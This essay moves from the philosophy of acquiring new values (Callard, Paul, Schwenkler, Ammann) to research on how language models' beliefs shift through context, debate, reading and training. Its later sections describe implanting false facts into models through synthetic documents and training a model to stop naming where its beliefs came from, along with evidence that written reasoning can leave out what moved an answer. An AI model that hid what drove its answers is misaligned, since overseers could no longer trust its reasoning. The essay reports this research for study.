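Since people can't choose their conclusions, the most obvious benefit of reasoning is some choice over the evidence they encounter. The walker who avoids the fence, for example, can reason that his flinch is out of date and decide to touch the wire until the flinch fades. A commuter who wonders whether she remembers only the bad days can start writing down when the bus arrives.

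Reasoning also lets her combine things that she learned separately. Her running estimate stood at 0.4 with a count of 20. Suppose that roadworks caused the delays, and that now they have ended only one bus in ten is late. After k more buses, the estimate will on average be

(8 + 0.1k) / (20 + k)

which falls back to 0.2 only when k reaches 40. If she instead puts together what one colleague said about the cause of the delays and what another said about the roadworks ending, she can revise her view before the next bus comes.

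She might make that connection unconsciously, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's reader did when she worked out who was at the door. But Carruthers's own account suggests that conscious thought would help, because broadcasting information makes it available to many systems at once, including those that would not otherwise have received it. If Ben had said "the bridge is closed" to himself as he started the car, he would probably have taken the other route.

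If Mercier and Sperber are right, checking is harder to do alone because people judge their own arguments leniently. The commuter may have counted one late bus three times because three colleagues mentioned it, and she has little reason to check for this until someone asks her which day each colleague meant.

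## How people come to hold new values

A commuter who suspects she is wrong to think the 8:10 train is usually late can check by writing down when it arrives. Someone who suspects he has undervalued classical music can't settle the matter that way. He can learn who wrote a symphony and how long it lasts, but if it bores him, these facts give him no reason to love it.

*Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) describes a man called Bill who has never been a fan of classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, starts listening to one piece every night before bed and buys an annual subscription to the symphony. He isn't trying to relax or impress anyone, and this takes time and money from things he already cares about. Suppose that two years later he loves the music.

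Bill has done more than change his opinion. According to Callard, who draws on Samuel Scheffler, someone who values a thing believes it is good, responds to it emotionally, sees it as giving her reasons to act, and thinks these attitudes are warranted. Callard believes opera is valuable, but says people who know her would be mystified if she went all the way to Germany to hear it. Similarly, a friend might have persuaded Bill in an afternoon that classical music is valuable, but he could still have been bored by it that evening.

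### The missing premise

One can argue that nobody reasons their way to a new value:

1. A person who reasons about what to value must start from what she already values and believes.
2. If the new value follows from these, it isn't really new. She has only worked out what her old values require.
3. If it doesn't follow from them, no reasoning available to her leads to it.
4. So nobody can reason their way to a really new value.

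Callard's return to eating meat illustrates the second premise. When she visited relatives in Hungary, she decided that refusing their food made her a bad guest, so she gave up vegetarianism and even tried to enjoy the meat. Her reason came from a value she already held, hospitality.

The third premise is close to Bernard Williams's view that a person has a reason to do something only if it serves motives he already has, or could reach by deliberating from them. In Williams's example, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he should join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing he cares about could lead him to enlist, Williams thinks the family are bluffing when they say he has a reason to.

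McDowell (2012) replied in *Might there be external reasons?* that Owen might come to see such a reason by conversion, meaning "an intelligible shift in motivational orientation" that reasoning from existing motives does not produce. The conversion need not be religious.

It is hard to see how such a shift could be rational. Bas van Fraassen raised this worry about scientific revolutions, in which the new theory may look absurd to someone who holds the old one. If that person imagines himself converted, he sees himself believing nonsense. Owen would have a similar problem, because picturing himself as a proud officer would only disgust him.

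Factual beliefs usually pose less of a problem than values because evidence can come from outside a person's existing views, as when a commuter sees that the bus is late. Faulkner (2019), in *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, adds that a new scientific theory can typically explain the successes of the old one, whereas people who change their ethical outlook may share no standard with their earlier selves. But some factual disagreements also lack a shared standard. If one person dates the Earth by the Bible and another by fossils, neither can defend their method without relying on it.

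One could also deny that people ever acquire new values. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, considers whether Garry, who learns to love poetry, has only discovered another source of the pleasure he valued all along. If the same is true of Bill, he should be happy to exchange his subscription for equally pleasant evenings of television. If he would feel that he was missing something, he values the music for its own sake, however he came to do so.

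Ammann argues that people form new values, and gives the example of a child who finds violence atrocious. The child may grow up to be a pacifist, or to support a powerful state that keeps the peace. The early feeling doesn't determine which, so the adult's view wasn't already present in the child. This example is more convincing than her argument that people must form new values because nobody starts life with an attitude to everything they will meet. Someone can often deal with a new situation by applying an old value.

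The argument's weak point is its third premise, which assumes that a person's starting point stays the same until she reaches the new value. But her experiences along the way may give her reasons she lacked at the beginning.

### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way and changes her preferences. Her examples include having a first child and the hypothetical case of becoming a vampire. In decision theory, a rational person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. Paul objects that people can't do this for a transformative experience because they don't know what it will be like or what they will want afterwards.

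Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Bill rates an evening at home as 6 out of 10 and an evening at the symphony as 3. If he came to love the music, he would rate the symphony as 9. If the class has a probability p of changing him in this way, the expected value of a later evening at the symphony is

9p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 6p

which is more than 6 if p is greater than 0.5. But this calculation uses preferences that Bill doesn't have yet. By his present preferences, the evening is worth 3 whatever p is, and he should stay at home. He also has no way of knowing that 9 is the right number. Friends who took the class can help him estimate p, but they can't show him what loving a symphony is like.

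Edna Ullmann-Margalit concluded that any answer to such a question arbitrarily favours either the old self or the new one. Paul allows that a person can choose the experience to discover what she would come to prefer. Callard objects that this would be an equally good reason to have a child or emigrate, so it doesn't explain why Bill signed up for a music class in particular. John Campbell's example of someone who takes a teaching job in a bad part of town points to another gap. Faulkner argues that the teacher cares mainly about the pupils, and much less about what the job will be like for her.

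Music is also a milder case than parenthood, since Bill can leave at the interval but a new parent can't undo having a child. Paul's account fits parenthood better, but in both cases it concerns the decision to have the experience. It doesn't settle whether Bill's later love of music responds to anything good in the music or is just an effect of sitting in a concert hall every month.

### Working towards a value

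Callard thinks people come to care about new things through a long process, and that it is a mistake to look for one big decision. As Thomason explains in *Aspiration*, Callard's book treats the moments when people decide to go ahead as only part of that process. Callard calls the process aspiration. It is rational, and the person works to care about something new, guided by a partial grasp of its value. Thomason quotes Callard's claim that people can act rationally on an idea of the good that they know "is not quite on target".

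In *Aspiration*, Callard gives the example of a student who wants a good grade in a music class but also wants to appreciate music. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls her Jane. Jane may promise herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony, but unlike her classmate Brad, she would refuse any way of getting the grade that didn't help her appreciate music.

Callard thinks that ordinary reasons can't explain why Jane listens. If she were listening only for the grade, she would be like Brad, and she doesn't yet love music enough to listen for its own sake. Callard concludes that Jane has a "proleptic" reason, a single reason with one side that appeals to the person she is now and another that reflects the person she is trying to become. According to *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), someone with such a reason knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the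 need to improve it.

Katsafanas doubts that we need a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. With practice, running became almost effortless, and he found new things to enjoy in it, such as a sense of control over his own fatigue. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though those reasons changed. He adds that people rarely understand their goals completely. For example, Jane can say that music seems valuable to her and that people she respects love it, which is enough to make sense of her listening. The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects instead that Callard's aspirants seem to respect what they pursue without desiring it.

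Callard and Katsafanas both describe a way to avoid the third premise, whether or not Callard needs proleptic reasons. Bill might start going to concerts because a friend recommends them. By June he recognises a theme when it comes back and wants to hear what the composer does with it. By the next winter, this is his main reason for going. At each stage he could have explained why he went, but in the first month he couldn't have given an argument that ended with his loving music.

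Bill is consciously trying to change, but he doesn't choose to be moved. He can only choose to go and listen, just as Ziff's detective chooses what evidence to examine but not whether it convinces her. When a slow movement first grips him, he may be deliberating no more than Emily was when she gradually realised that she should leave her doctorate.

### Conversion without deliberation

Suppose that Bill never takes the class. Walking home one night, he hears a string quartet through an open window, stands there until it finishes, and from then on can't imagine living without such music. He hasn't weighed anything, but one could still say that he is responding to reasons. McDowell links conversion to considering a matter correctly, so a convert may come to appreciate reasons that already existed but that he could not have reached from his old motives. Schwenkler (2020), in *Risking Belief*,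 likewise assumes that a conversion can result from a person's rational faculties working properly.

Cottingham, in *Conversion, Self-discovery and Moral Change*, observes that intellectual arguments seldom change anyone's religious allegiance. He thinks that conversions, whether sudden like St Paul's or slow like St Augustine's, involve a feeling of being required to change. He finds a similar demand in a poem by Rilke, in which a man looks at a headless statue of Apollo and feels that he must change his life. This describes the experience well, but people also feel such demands when they join terrible causes, so the feeling doesn't prove that the change is good.

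Faulkner denies that conversion is a rational process at all. He likens the light and the voice on the road to Damascus to a blow to the head, because they changed St Paul's outlook without giving him a reason for the change that he could have recognised beforehand. In his view, a person can rationally do things that make conversion more likely, much as someone lies down and waits for sleep. Pascal gave this kind of advice when he told doubters to take holy water and have masses said.

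As with Emily, it helps to ask what the change depended on. Perhaps Bill had just fallen in love, and almost any sound would have enchanted him. Or perhaps he stopped because of the way the viola answered the violins, and would have walked on if the playing had been clumsy. In the second case he was responding to the music, even if Faulkner is right that the old Bill would not have recognised the viola's part as a reason. Similarly, someone who suddenly sees a rabbit in a drawing he had always taken for a duck doesn't infer the rabbit, but the lines on the paper still explain why he sees it. They also explain why he saw a duck, so this kind of responsiveness doesn't show that a new outlook is better than the old one.

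Many conversions are less sudden and leave more room for reasoning. Faulkner discusses Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow nation. For Crow warriors, courage had meant planting a stick in the ground during battle and refusing to retreat from it. Once the Crow moved to a reservation, nobody could be courageous in this way. Plenty Coups had dreamed about the chickadee, a bird that learns from others, and he came to think that courage lay in listening and learning what the Crow must do to keep their land. Faulkner counts this as a conversion, but Plenty Coups still had to interpret his dream in light of their new situation. He drew some of the premises he needed from the old Crow way of life, including the belief that dreams revealed the order of the universe.

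### Avoiding what might change one's mind

Schwenkler finds a puzzle in how someone should decide whether to have an experience that might convert her. Suppose a woman believes that eating meat is wrong, and a friend offers her a book that may well persuade her otherwise. As she sees it now, the book would replace a true belief with a false one, which seems a reason not to read it. She knows that she would be pleased with the change afterwards, but she thinks a misguided meat-eater would feel exactly that way.

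Refusing to read any book that threatens one's beliefs would be dogmatic. But caution can be reasonable, as when a secret agent considers whether months among extremists will soften her opposition to them. Schwenkler rejects always taking the risk, because people are bad at resisting plausible falsehoods. He thinks going ahead cautiously isn't enough either, because a person may become less careful, and she won't learn anything if she judges every new claim by the beliefs it threatens.

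Schwenkler's answer depends on the difference between knowledge and belief. If someone knows that an extremist ideology is false, that fact can be her reason for avoiding experiences that would make her accept it, but she can't justify avoiding them this way if she merely believes it is false. When she doesn't know, she should welcome experiences through which she can learn how things are, such as philosophical argument, and be wary of those that would control her beliefs, such as life in a manipulative cult.

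An obvious objection is that dogmatists also think they know. Schwenkler replies that he is explaining how avoiding a conversion can be rational, not how to tell when it is. He accepts that someone with a radically false view of the world may be too ignorant to choose the experience that would correct it, unless something else draws her to that experience, such as an invitation from someone she loves.

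A calculation shows why the kind of experience matters even to someone who only believes. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the woman is 90% confident that eating meat is wrong. She thinks the book has an 80% chance of changing her mind if she is mistaken, but only a 5% chance if she is right. If it does change her mind, the probability that she was mistaken is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

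so she can expect that, if she changes her mind, she will probably be right to. A cult that persuades 80% of its recruits whatever the truth is would leave the probability at 0.1. She should therefore read the book and avoid the cult, though she is equally confident about meat in both cases.

This solves only part of the puzzle, because her estimates of reliability may depend on the beliefs at stake. In one of Schwenkler's examples, an atheist thinks religious experience is largely hallucination, and will view a revival meeting the way he views a cult. The calculation also assumes that there is a truth the book can get right or wrong, and it is less clear what would make Bill right or wrong to love symphonies.

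### Learning to love something and being made to

Jane rewards herself with chocolate for listening to a symphony, and an experimenter trying to condition her to like symphonies might give her chocolate too. If she acquired only a pleasant association, she would enjoy an orchestra that had lost its place as much as one that was playing well. Her enjoyment will depend on what she hears if she has learned to appreciate music. However, a cult member may also respond to fine details, such as whether a sermon is orthodox. To tell conditioning from learned appreciation, we therefore need to know something about how the person acquired the value as well as how it works now.

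Ammann calls a change of values legitimate or illegitimate according to how it comes about, whatever the resulting value is. She gives three examples of people who come to love jazz:

- Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love the music.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz. It uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it.
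- Finley had no particular opinion about jazz until a recommendation system began showing them videos about it. A few weeks later they are obsessed.

Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's doesn't, although they end up loving the same thing. Ammann suggests that the difference is how far each person directs the change, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time, but the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so, even if she went to the first meeting freely. Finley's case is in between, since nobody forced them to watch, but the company chose the videos largely for its own profit and may have encouraged a compulsive habit. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

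Ammann offers this as a starting point, and it needs refinement. A woman who chooses to have a child can't stop the resulting change in her values halfway through, but that doesn't make the change illegitimate. Her free choice to begin may not be enough to explain why, since Elsa may also have chosen freely. A better explanation may be that the mother can still question her new values, talk to people who don't share them and change how she lives, while the cult tries to prevent Elsa from doing any of these things.

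Children are a harder case because they direct so little of their own upbringing. Callard accepts that parents and teachers may shape young children's values through trust, compulsion and rewards, without the children understanding what they are supposed to gain. She thinks it would be disrespectful to treat college students this way. Whether these methods are legitimate therefore seems to depend partly on how capable the person is of directing their own development.

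### Whether consciousness makes the difference

Deliberation might explain why Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, since he thought about his and the cult bypassed her reasoning. To test this explanation, we need a legitimate change made without deliberation and an illegitimate one reached through explicit argument.

An example from Alasdair MacIntyre may show how someone can come to hold a new value without deliberating about it. An adult pays a child in sweets to play chess. At first the child plays only for the sweets and would cheat to get them. With luck, the child later comes to enjoy the analysis, imagination and competition that chess involves, and then has a reason to play well without cheating. The child thinks consciously about many moves but need never consider whether chess is worth caring about. If the child is free to lose interest when the sweets run out, there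 seems to be nothing wrong with the change.

A woman whose colleague plays cello suites on the office radio may find after some months that she looks forward to them, though she never decided to listen and nobody set out to change her taste. By Callard's standard, the change is her own work only if she made it because she saw a reason to become someone who loves them. But she could have asked for another station at any time, and she would lose interest in the suites if a worse player recorded them. Her new love of the cello seems legitimate, so a change of values can be legitimate even if the person didn't set out to make it.

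For the second candidate, suppose Elsa's cult gives up its drugs and holds seminars. Her teachers present long arguments for the supremacy of jazz, and she thinks hard about every step. But they have removed all other music from the building, they expel anyone who raises a good objection, and they tell her that her remaining doubts prove how badly her parents damaged her ear. She can explain her reasons, and they persuade her. The change is still illegitimate, because her teachers control everything that might have shown her where the arguments fail.

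A bad argument doesn't by itself make a change in someone's values illegitimate. Schwenkler points out that a philosopher with an invalid argument may move readers by mere persuasion and leave them understanding less than before. If she offers the argument honestly and readers are free to read her critics, those it persuades have made a mistake they can correct. An argument also doesn't show what caused a change, since people often find their reasons after reaching a verdict.

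Awareness also matters because people can't correct a change they haven't noticed, and the experiments with one-sided texts and slanted writing assistants suggest that they often don't notice. Finley can close the app at any time, but may see no reason to if they believe they always cared this much about jazz. A diary from before the videos began would help. If it showed that Finley used to spend every Saturday with friends they now hardly see, Finley could ask whether they are happy with the change, and watch fewer videos for a month to find out what they miss.

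## Belief change in language models: weights, context and written reasoning

Finley would need an old diary to find out how the videos had changed their views. A researcher studying a language model can record every word it receives, run it again with one sentence removed, and compare the answers. She can also have it answer without writing any reasoning. Researchers can't do this with a person, so language models allow a cleaner test of whether a change of view needs explicit reasoning, provided that what changes in them is enough like a belief.

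A language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Suppose that a model puts the chance of the 8:10 being late at 20%. Someone could change this answer in three places:

1. The weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model turns a text into probabilities. A developer could train the model on a year of passengers' complaints, which would adjust the weights slightly at each step to make such texts more probable.
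2. The internal activity that the context produces. A user could paste in a log of ten journeys. The weights would stay the same, but the numbers that the model computes with them (its activations) would differ, and so might the answer.
3. The chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The user could ask the model to count the late buses first. The count then joins the context, and the model computes its answer from a text that includes it.

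A change in the weights lasts across conversations, but changes that exist only in the context or written reasoning disappear when the user starts a new conversation, unless the product has saved notes from the old one.

### In what sense a model believes anything

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does. "Belief" has only that sense here. A model believes that the 8:10 is often late if its answers and actions fit that claim across different questions. The belief is firm if its answers and actions still fit the claim when someone objects.

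The concept of conscious access applies fairly well to models, because researchers can test whether a model can report a piece of information, reason from it and use it to control its behavior. But none of the experiments below tests for felt experience. In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) leaves open whether a model feels its own transitions between ideas, and argues that no rule for updating could settle the question.

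### How context can do the work of training

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, an attention layer gathers information from the rest of the text. It passes the result to an ordinary neural network, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix, W. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that deleting the context and changing W in the right way gives exactly the same output.

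Let x be the token at which the model is computing its answer. Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for x alone, and A(C, x) its output when the context C is present. The change to W is

ΔW = [W(A(C, x) − A(x))] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The expression in square brackets is the difference the context makes after multiplication by W. The rest of the formula makes the new matrix add exactly this difference when its input is A(x). The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries of A(x). ΔW has rank 1, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

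For example, suppose A(x) is (2, 0), A(C, x) is (2, 1), and W has the rows (1, 3) and (0, 2). With the context, W produces (5, 2). The formula gives a ΔW with the rows (1.5, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives a matrix with the rows (2.5, 3) and (1, 2), which also produces (5, 2) from the context-free (2, 0).

The formula requires that A(x) is not zero, and this simple version covers only one block (an attention layer and the network after it) without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Real transformers have many blocks and use skip connections. Dherin and colleagues derive a version for them that adds a vector as well as changing the matrices. When they tested it on a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, the two computations agreed to about a millionth. ΔW also depends on x, so in general no single change to the weights reproduces a context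 exactly for every token.

The model's computation is equivalent to one that uses ΔW, but the model never computes ΔW itself. The equivalence holds for any prompt and for a network with random weights, so it can't show that the model has learned anything from the context. Dherin and colleagues describe the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, the usual method of training, but acknowledge that any series of additions to the weights could be written that way. Their experiments are better evidence of learning, because on the regression problems the implied changes reduced the model's errors in much the same way as actual training on the same examples.

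The theorem shows that context can have the same effect as a change in weights before the model has written a word. Experiments are needed to find out whether that effect is the one the evidence warrants.

### What 64 coin tosses are worth

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with coins in *Same Answer, Different Future*. Someone who starts with no idea how biased a coin is, and sees k heads in n tosses, should give heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. This formula is the same running estimate used for the late buses, with a starting value of 0.5 and a starting count of 2.

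The answer alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An observer who has seen 48 heads in 64 tosses should say 49/66, or 0.74, and one who has seen 12 heads in 16 should say 13/18, or 0.72. If both then see 16 more tosses with only 4 heads, the first should drop to 53/82, or 0.65, and the second to 17/34, or 0.50.

Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models (ones whose developers publish the weights) either a list of 64 results or a sentence stating the totals. The models had between 8 billion and 397 billion weights and answered without writing any reasoning. The researchers then added sixteen new tosses and measured how strongly the final answer followed the old proportion of heads (a) and the new one (S). The old evidence is worth

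w = 16 × a / S

new tosses. For an ideal observer a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64, whether the evidence came as a list or as totals. When the researchers asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, they got these values:

| Model | 64 results listed | Totals stated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24 | 13 |
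| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 |

The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the listed results counted as 24 tosses for Qwen3-32B and the totals as 128. Across both questions, the list counted as between 20 and 53 tosses and the totals as between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

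Li and colleagues also selected cases in which a list and a set of totals had produced almost the same answer. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the sixteen new tosses then moved the answer 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after totals as after a list. In Qwen3.8-27B, the new tosses moved the answer 2.5 times as far after a list as after totals, and in Qwen3-32B they moved it about equally far in either case.

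They propose that the models keep no count of the evidence and instead work out an answer from the text each time. In terms of the commuter's rule, a model can produce the estimate m without having a reliable count n. In one test that supports this, the researchers stopped Llama-3.1-8B from drawing on the first 48 of 64 results. The remaining evidence was then worth only 29% as much as the full list, even though the model had processed the last 16 results with the earlier ones in view.

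Li and colleagues also installed an answer directly, by adding a pattern to the model's activations. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the installed answer remained in one of the two models with 8 billion weights and 24% in the other, compared with a little over 40% of an answer based on real results. A neutral passage about a library left the installed answer in place, so the new evidence was what removed it. But in Qwen3.8-27B the installed answer lasted about as well as one based on real results, so the finding may not hold for every design.

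Qwen3.8-27B is the most like the commuter. Its estimates followed the proportion of heads in a list almost perfectly, but it could seldom count those heads correctly when asked, so the estimates didn't come from a tally it could report.

### Counting first

The researchers then let three of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B, reason in writing before they answered. The models wrote down the old totals, added the new ones and answered from the sum. Now 64 tosses were worth between 58 and 67, however the researchers had presented them. Without the reasoning, the list had been worth 17 to 30 to these models and the totals 16 to 107. (The researchers put some of these questions to the models in a different format, so the figures don't all match the table.)

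The models often miscounted, and their answers then usually followed the written count. In one case Qwen3-32B had a list with 27 heads, wrote that there were 26, and answered 41% when the right answer was 42%. Where a miscount made a difference, the answer matched the written number in 179 of 183 cases for Qwen3.8-27B and in 33 of 38 for Qwen3-32B. So the written reasoning affected the answer, rather than just justifying one the model had already settled on.

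The reasoning helped because the models had toss results to count. When the context only said that a source put the chance of heads at 25%, the models handled it differently in their written reasoning. Some ignored the source once there were real tosses, and others calculated how likely the source was to be right. Counting also took many tokens, with the median for a list of 64 results ranging from about 1,900 to 11,000 depending on the model.

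Newer commercial models did better on the same task. Gemini 4 Argon, with its reasoning switched off, treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 64, whether they were listed or given as totals. Claude Opus 5.5 treated them as worth 66, but its reasoning can't be switched off completely. GPT-6 Sol gave listed tosses their full value or slightly more, but treated the totals as worth only 39 to 49. Outsiders can't inspect how these models compute their answers, so a good score might come from a better silent process or from counting that users don't see.

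### Answers that look Bayesian

A model that answers 0.74 after 48 heads in 64 tosses has given the answer that Bayes' rule requires. This doesn't show that the model updates by Bayes' rule, because most of the nine models would then respond to new tosses in a way the rule forbids. Even responding correctly to new tosses wouldn't show how a model updates. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly does this, and it might be writing out the totals, keeping a running estimate or using some method nobody has thought of.

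Wu cautions more broadly that Bayes' rule specifies only how to redistribute confidence among claims a learner already understands. Correct predictions therefore don't show how she came to understand them, or whether she believes them or is only reasoning from a supposition. In an example Wu borrows from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, someone looks at a cloth by candlelight and adjusts her confidence that it is green, blue or violet. A formula can describe the adjustment, but not how she acquired the idea of green. A model trained only on text has read other people's reports of coins but has never seen one land, and Wu argues that correct predictions can't show whether that difference matters.

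A language model that gives too little weight to the amount of evidence may still have beliefs. People tend to make the same mistake, as the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992, and we don't conclude from this that people have no beliefs.

### Long conversations and long reading

Unlike questions about a coin, much of what people discuss with language models has no right answer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question before and after a task. In some trials, two models debated a moral dilemma or a request that raised safety concerns, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by political writers, or did its own research on the web, before answering questions on subjects such as gun control.

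The researchers measured what the models said and what they did. For the second, they gave a model a practical task with several tools and recorded which side of the issue its choice of tool implied. Someone who claims to support veganism, for instance, might be expected to book a vegan restaurant. The table shows the percentage of answers or choices that changed.

| | Debate: said | Debate: did | Reading: said | Reading: did | Research: said | Research: did |
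|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

One-sided persuasion moved GPT-5 even further, changing 72.7% of its answers when the other model used information to persuade it. Reading mostly moved stated opinions towards the writers' political views.

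Geng and colleagues' results are more mixed than their summary, which says that behaviour changed in line with stated beliefs. After a debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its choices much more often than its answers, while DeepSeek V3.1 did the reverse. Stated answers shifted within the first few rounds of persuasion, whereas behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Even if a model changed its answers and its choices equally often, that wouldn't show that they changed together, because it could change its answers on one set of questions and its choices on another. The smallest shifts may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers when asked the same question again.

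It isn't clear that the debaters were persuaded. A language model continues the text it is given, and after ten rounds that text includes a lot of argument that the model wrote itself. The model might have changed its answer because of the other side's arguments, or just because the new answer was a likely continuation of the transcript. Reading avoids this problem and produced smaller shifts, but the reading tests used different questions, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

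To find out what in the reading caused the change, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question. Even with 200 sentences missing from conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 83% to 90% of its answers. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing mattered more than particular information. But when Grok 4 received only the relevant sentences, it changed 77% to 90% of its answers, so those sentences were nearly enough by themselves. A long political book repeats its argument many times, so either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text may be enough.

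### Facts trained into the weights

Training can change a model's answers without giving it anything to reason about at the time. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that took a false claim for granted, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They then trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text of these documents. They compared this method with two others, putting a persuasive instruction in the context and making a targeted edit to the weights that store a particular fact.

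The researchers tested each belief in three ways. They gave the model tasks that depend indirectly on the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged the claim, for instance by telling the model that its training had included something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. They also checked whether the model's activations for the false claim resembled its activations for true ones.

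The surgical edits did poorly throughout. The instruction worked well on indirect questions, but the model often gave up the claim under pressure. The trained beliefs mostly survived both tests, unless the claim was blatantly false. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Ben was similarly inconsistent about the closed bridge.

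Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason in writing, and told it to think critically about whether its knowledge was reliable. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. In one case the model wrote that 350°F was common advice and then settled on 450°F. It may have done so because it could draw only on what training had left in its weights, including thousands of documents in favour of 450°F, rather than because it was defending a verdict as a person might. Elsa's reasoning failed for a similar reason when her teachers controlled everything she heard.

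The evidence from activations is mixed. An ordinary test for truth classed most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter test, which searched for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, detected most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible. Slocum and colleagues point out that this difference may reflect the style of the artificial documents rather than disbelief.

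Sutradhar and Roger tried to get the same effect from the context. They trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a marked slot in the prompt, so that the model would learn to treat anything in the slot as true. They tested it on facts it had never seen, and counted a success only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the slot. On simple questions the success rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Most of the early failures occurred because the untrained model, though it often went along with the fact, nearly always said where it had got it. When a user pushed back, the trained model gave up its facts more readily than models trained on a single fact.

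### Whether written reasoning names what moved the answer

The miscounted coins show that written reasoning can determine an answer, but the reasoning may still leave out other influences on that answer. Researchers usually test for this by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the hint changes the answer, honest and complete reasoning should mention it. A 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, found that models' reasoning does not always do so.

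The problem also arises without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might argue for "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and argue for "yes" again when the question is reversed. Both arguments can't be right, so something other than the arguments is probably producing the "yes". Models that write long reasoning before they answer did better but were still not entirely faithful.

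*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several other methods. One group of researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. Another found three early reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones, but tested them only with hints about what the user wanted to hear. According to the review, faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A model's reasoning may also be accurate but hard to monitor because it omits an important factor.

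This omission resembles the shoppers' failure to mention the position of the stockings, but developers can also train it into a model. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for acting on a fact without attributing it to the prompt in either its answer or its reasoning. The model also became less likely to name the source on new kinds of question. They warn that this makes their measure harder to trust, because a model may learn to stop mentioning a claim's source without believing the claim any more deeply.

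### What a model could put into words

A model might be able to report a consideration that is missing from its written reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a tool for finding such considerations, called the Jacobian lens. They used many contexts to estimate how each pattern of activity tends to affect the words the model eventually produces. The lens uses these estimates to translate activity in a middle layer into the words that activity makes more likely, whether or not the model goes on to write them.

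According to MindBlog's summary of the argument, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a small set of these patterns is available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most of the model's processing is automatic and inaccessible. This is close to what Block meant by access and resembles the broadcasting in Carruthers's account. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the finding as inspired by global neuronal workspace theory, which concerns the human brain. The likeness between the model and the brain is functional. Hugging Face's *J-Space* notes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

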